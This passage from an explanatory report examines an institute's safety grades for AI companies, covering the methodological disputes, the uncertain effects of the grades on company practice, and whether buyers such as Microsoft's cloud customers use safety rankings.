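OpenAI's average was 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If one of the seven experts had graded OpenAI one step higher throughout, its average would have risen by about 0.04, enough to keep its C+. The overall ranking is more believable than any single change in grade, since the same three companies led every time.

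Mistral objected to its grade, and the method is open to dispute. Five companies answered the institute's questionnaire, but Mistral did not. A company may get a low grade because it publishes little as well as because its practices are poor. The indicators include whether a company answered the questionnaire and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's campaign, although these are only two of the 37 indicators.

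No one seems to have measured whether this index's grades have changed what companies do. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI developers often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but the index may not have prompted that update. Deadlines under American and European law were approaching at the time, and several other companies also updated their frameworks.

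OpenAI's behaviour shows the same difficulty. In July 2026 the institute recommended that OpenAI assess a model's risks before, not after, using it broadly within the company. By September OpenAI required alignment tests before such use, but it attributed its stricter internal controls to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities. As far as its published rules show, it had not followed another of the institute's recommendations, to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

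A convincing study would need to compare companies that expected a grade with similar ones that didn't. That may be impossible with nine companies, most of which face the same laws and news. Researchers could at least check whether companies are quicker to fix the failings an index identifies than those it leaves out.

### Do buyers use safety ratings?

Microsoft sells access to many companies' models through its cloud service. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft planned to rank those models by safety, alongside its existing rankings for quality, cost and speed. The planned tests included one on hateful language and one on knowledge useful for making biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

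A model that knows less looks safer on the weapons test, so the test favours weak models, as EuroSafeAI's slider can. A capable model that reliably refuses dangerous requests may score badly. Microsoft also sells its own models and those of its partner OpenAI, so its financial interest varies between the products it ranks.

No published evidence shows that the ranking has changed what customers buy. Microsoft is best placed to find out, because it records how much customers use each model. It could compare usage before and after a safety rank appeared, much as Hartzmark and Sussman did for Morningstar's globe ratings of funds. Fund investors responded to the globes, so an effect on AI buyers is plausible. But switching is harder for a company that has built its software around one model than for a fund investor.

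*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with better documents, cleaner code and lower costs, and compares the model with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on price and performance. This suggests that OpenAI expects customers to notice these qualities. It is only a hint about how much buyers care about safety, since they may check it separately or take it for granted in a product from a large company.

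Large organisations may also use safety ratings in purchasing decisions that they never publish. In the best-documented case in the institute's index, Anthropic, the company with the highest safety grade, refused the US Defense Department's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract as a result. The grade didn't cause the loss, but the case shows that a buyer may want fewer restrictions than would earn a high safety rating.
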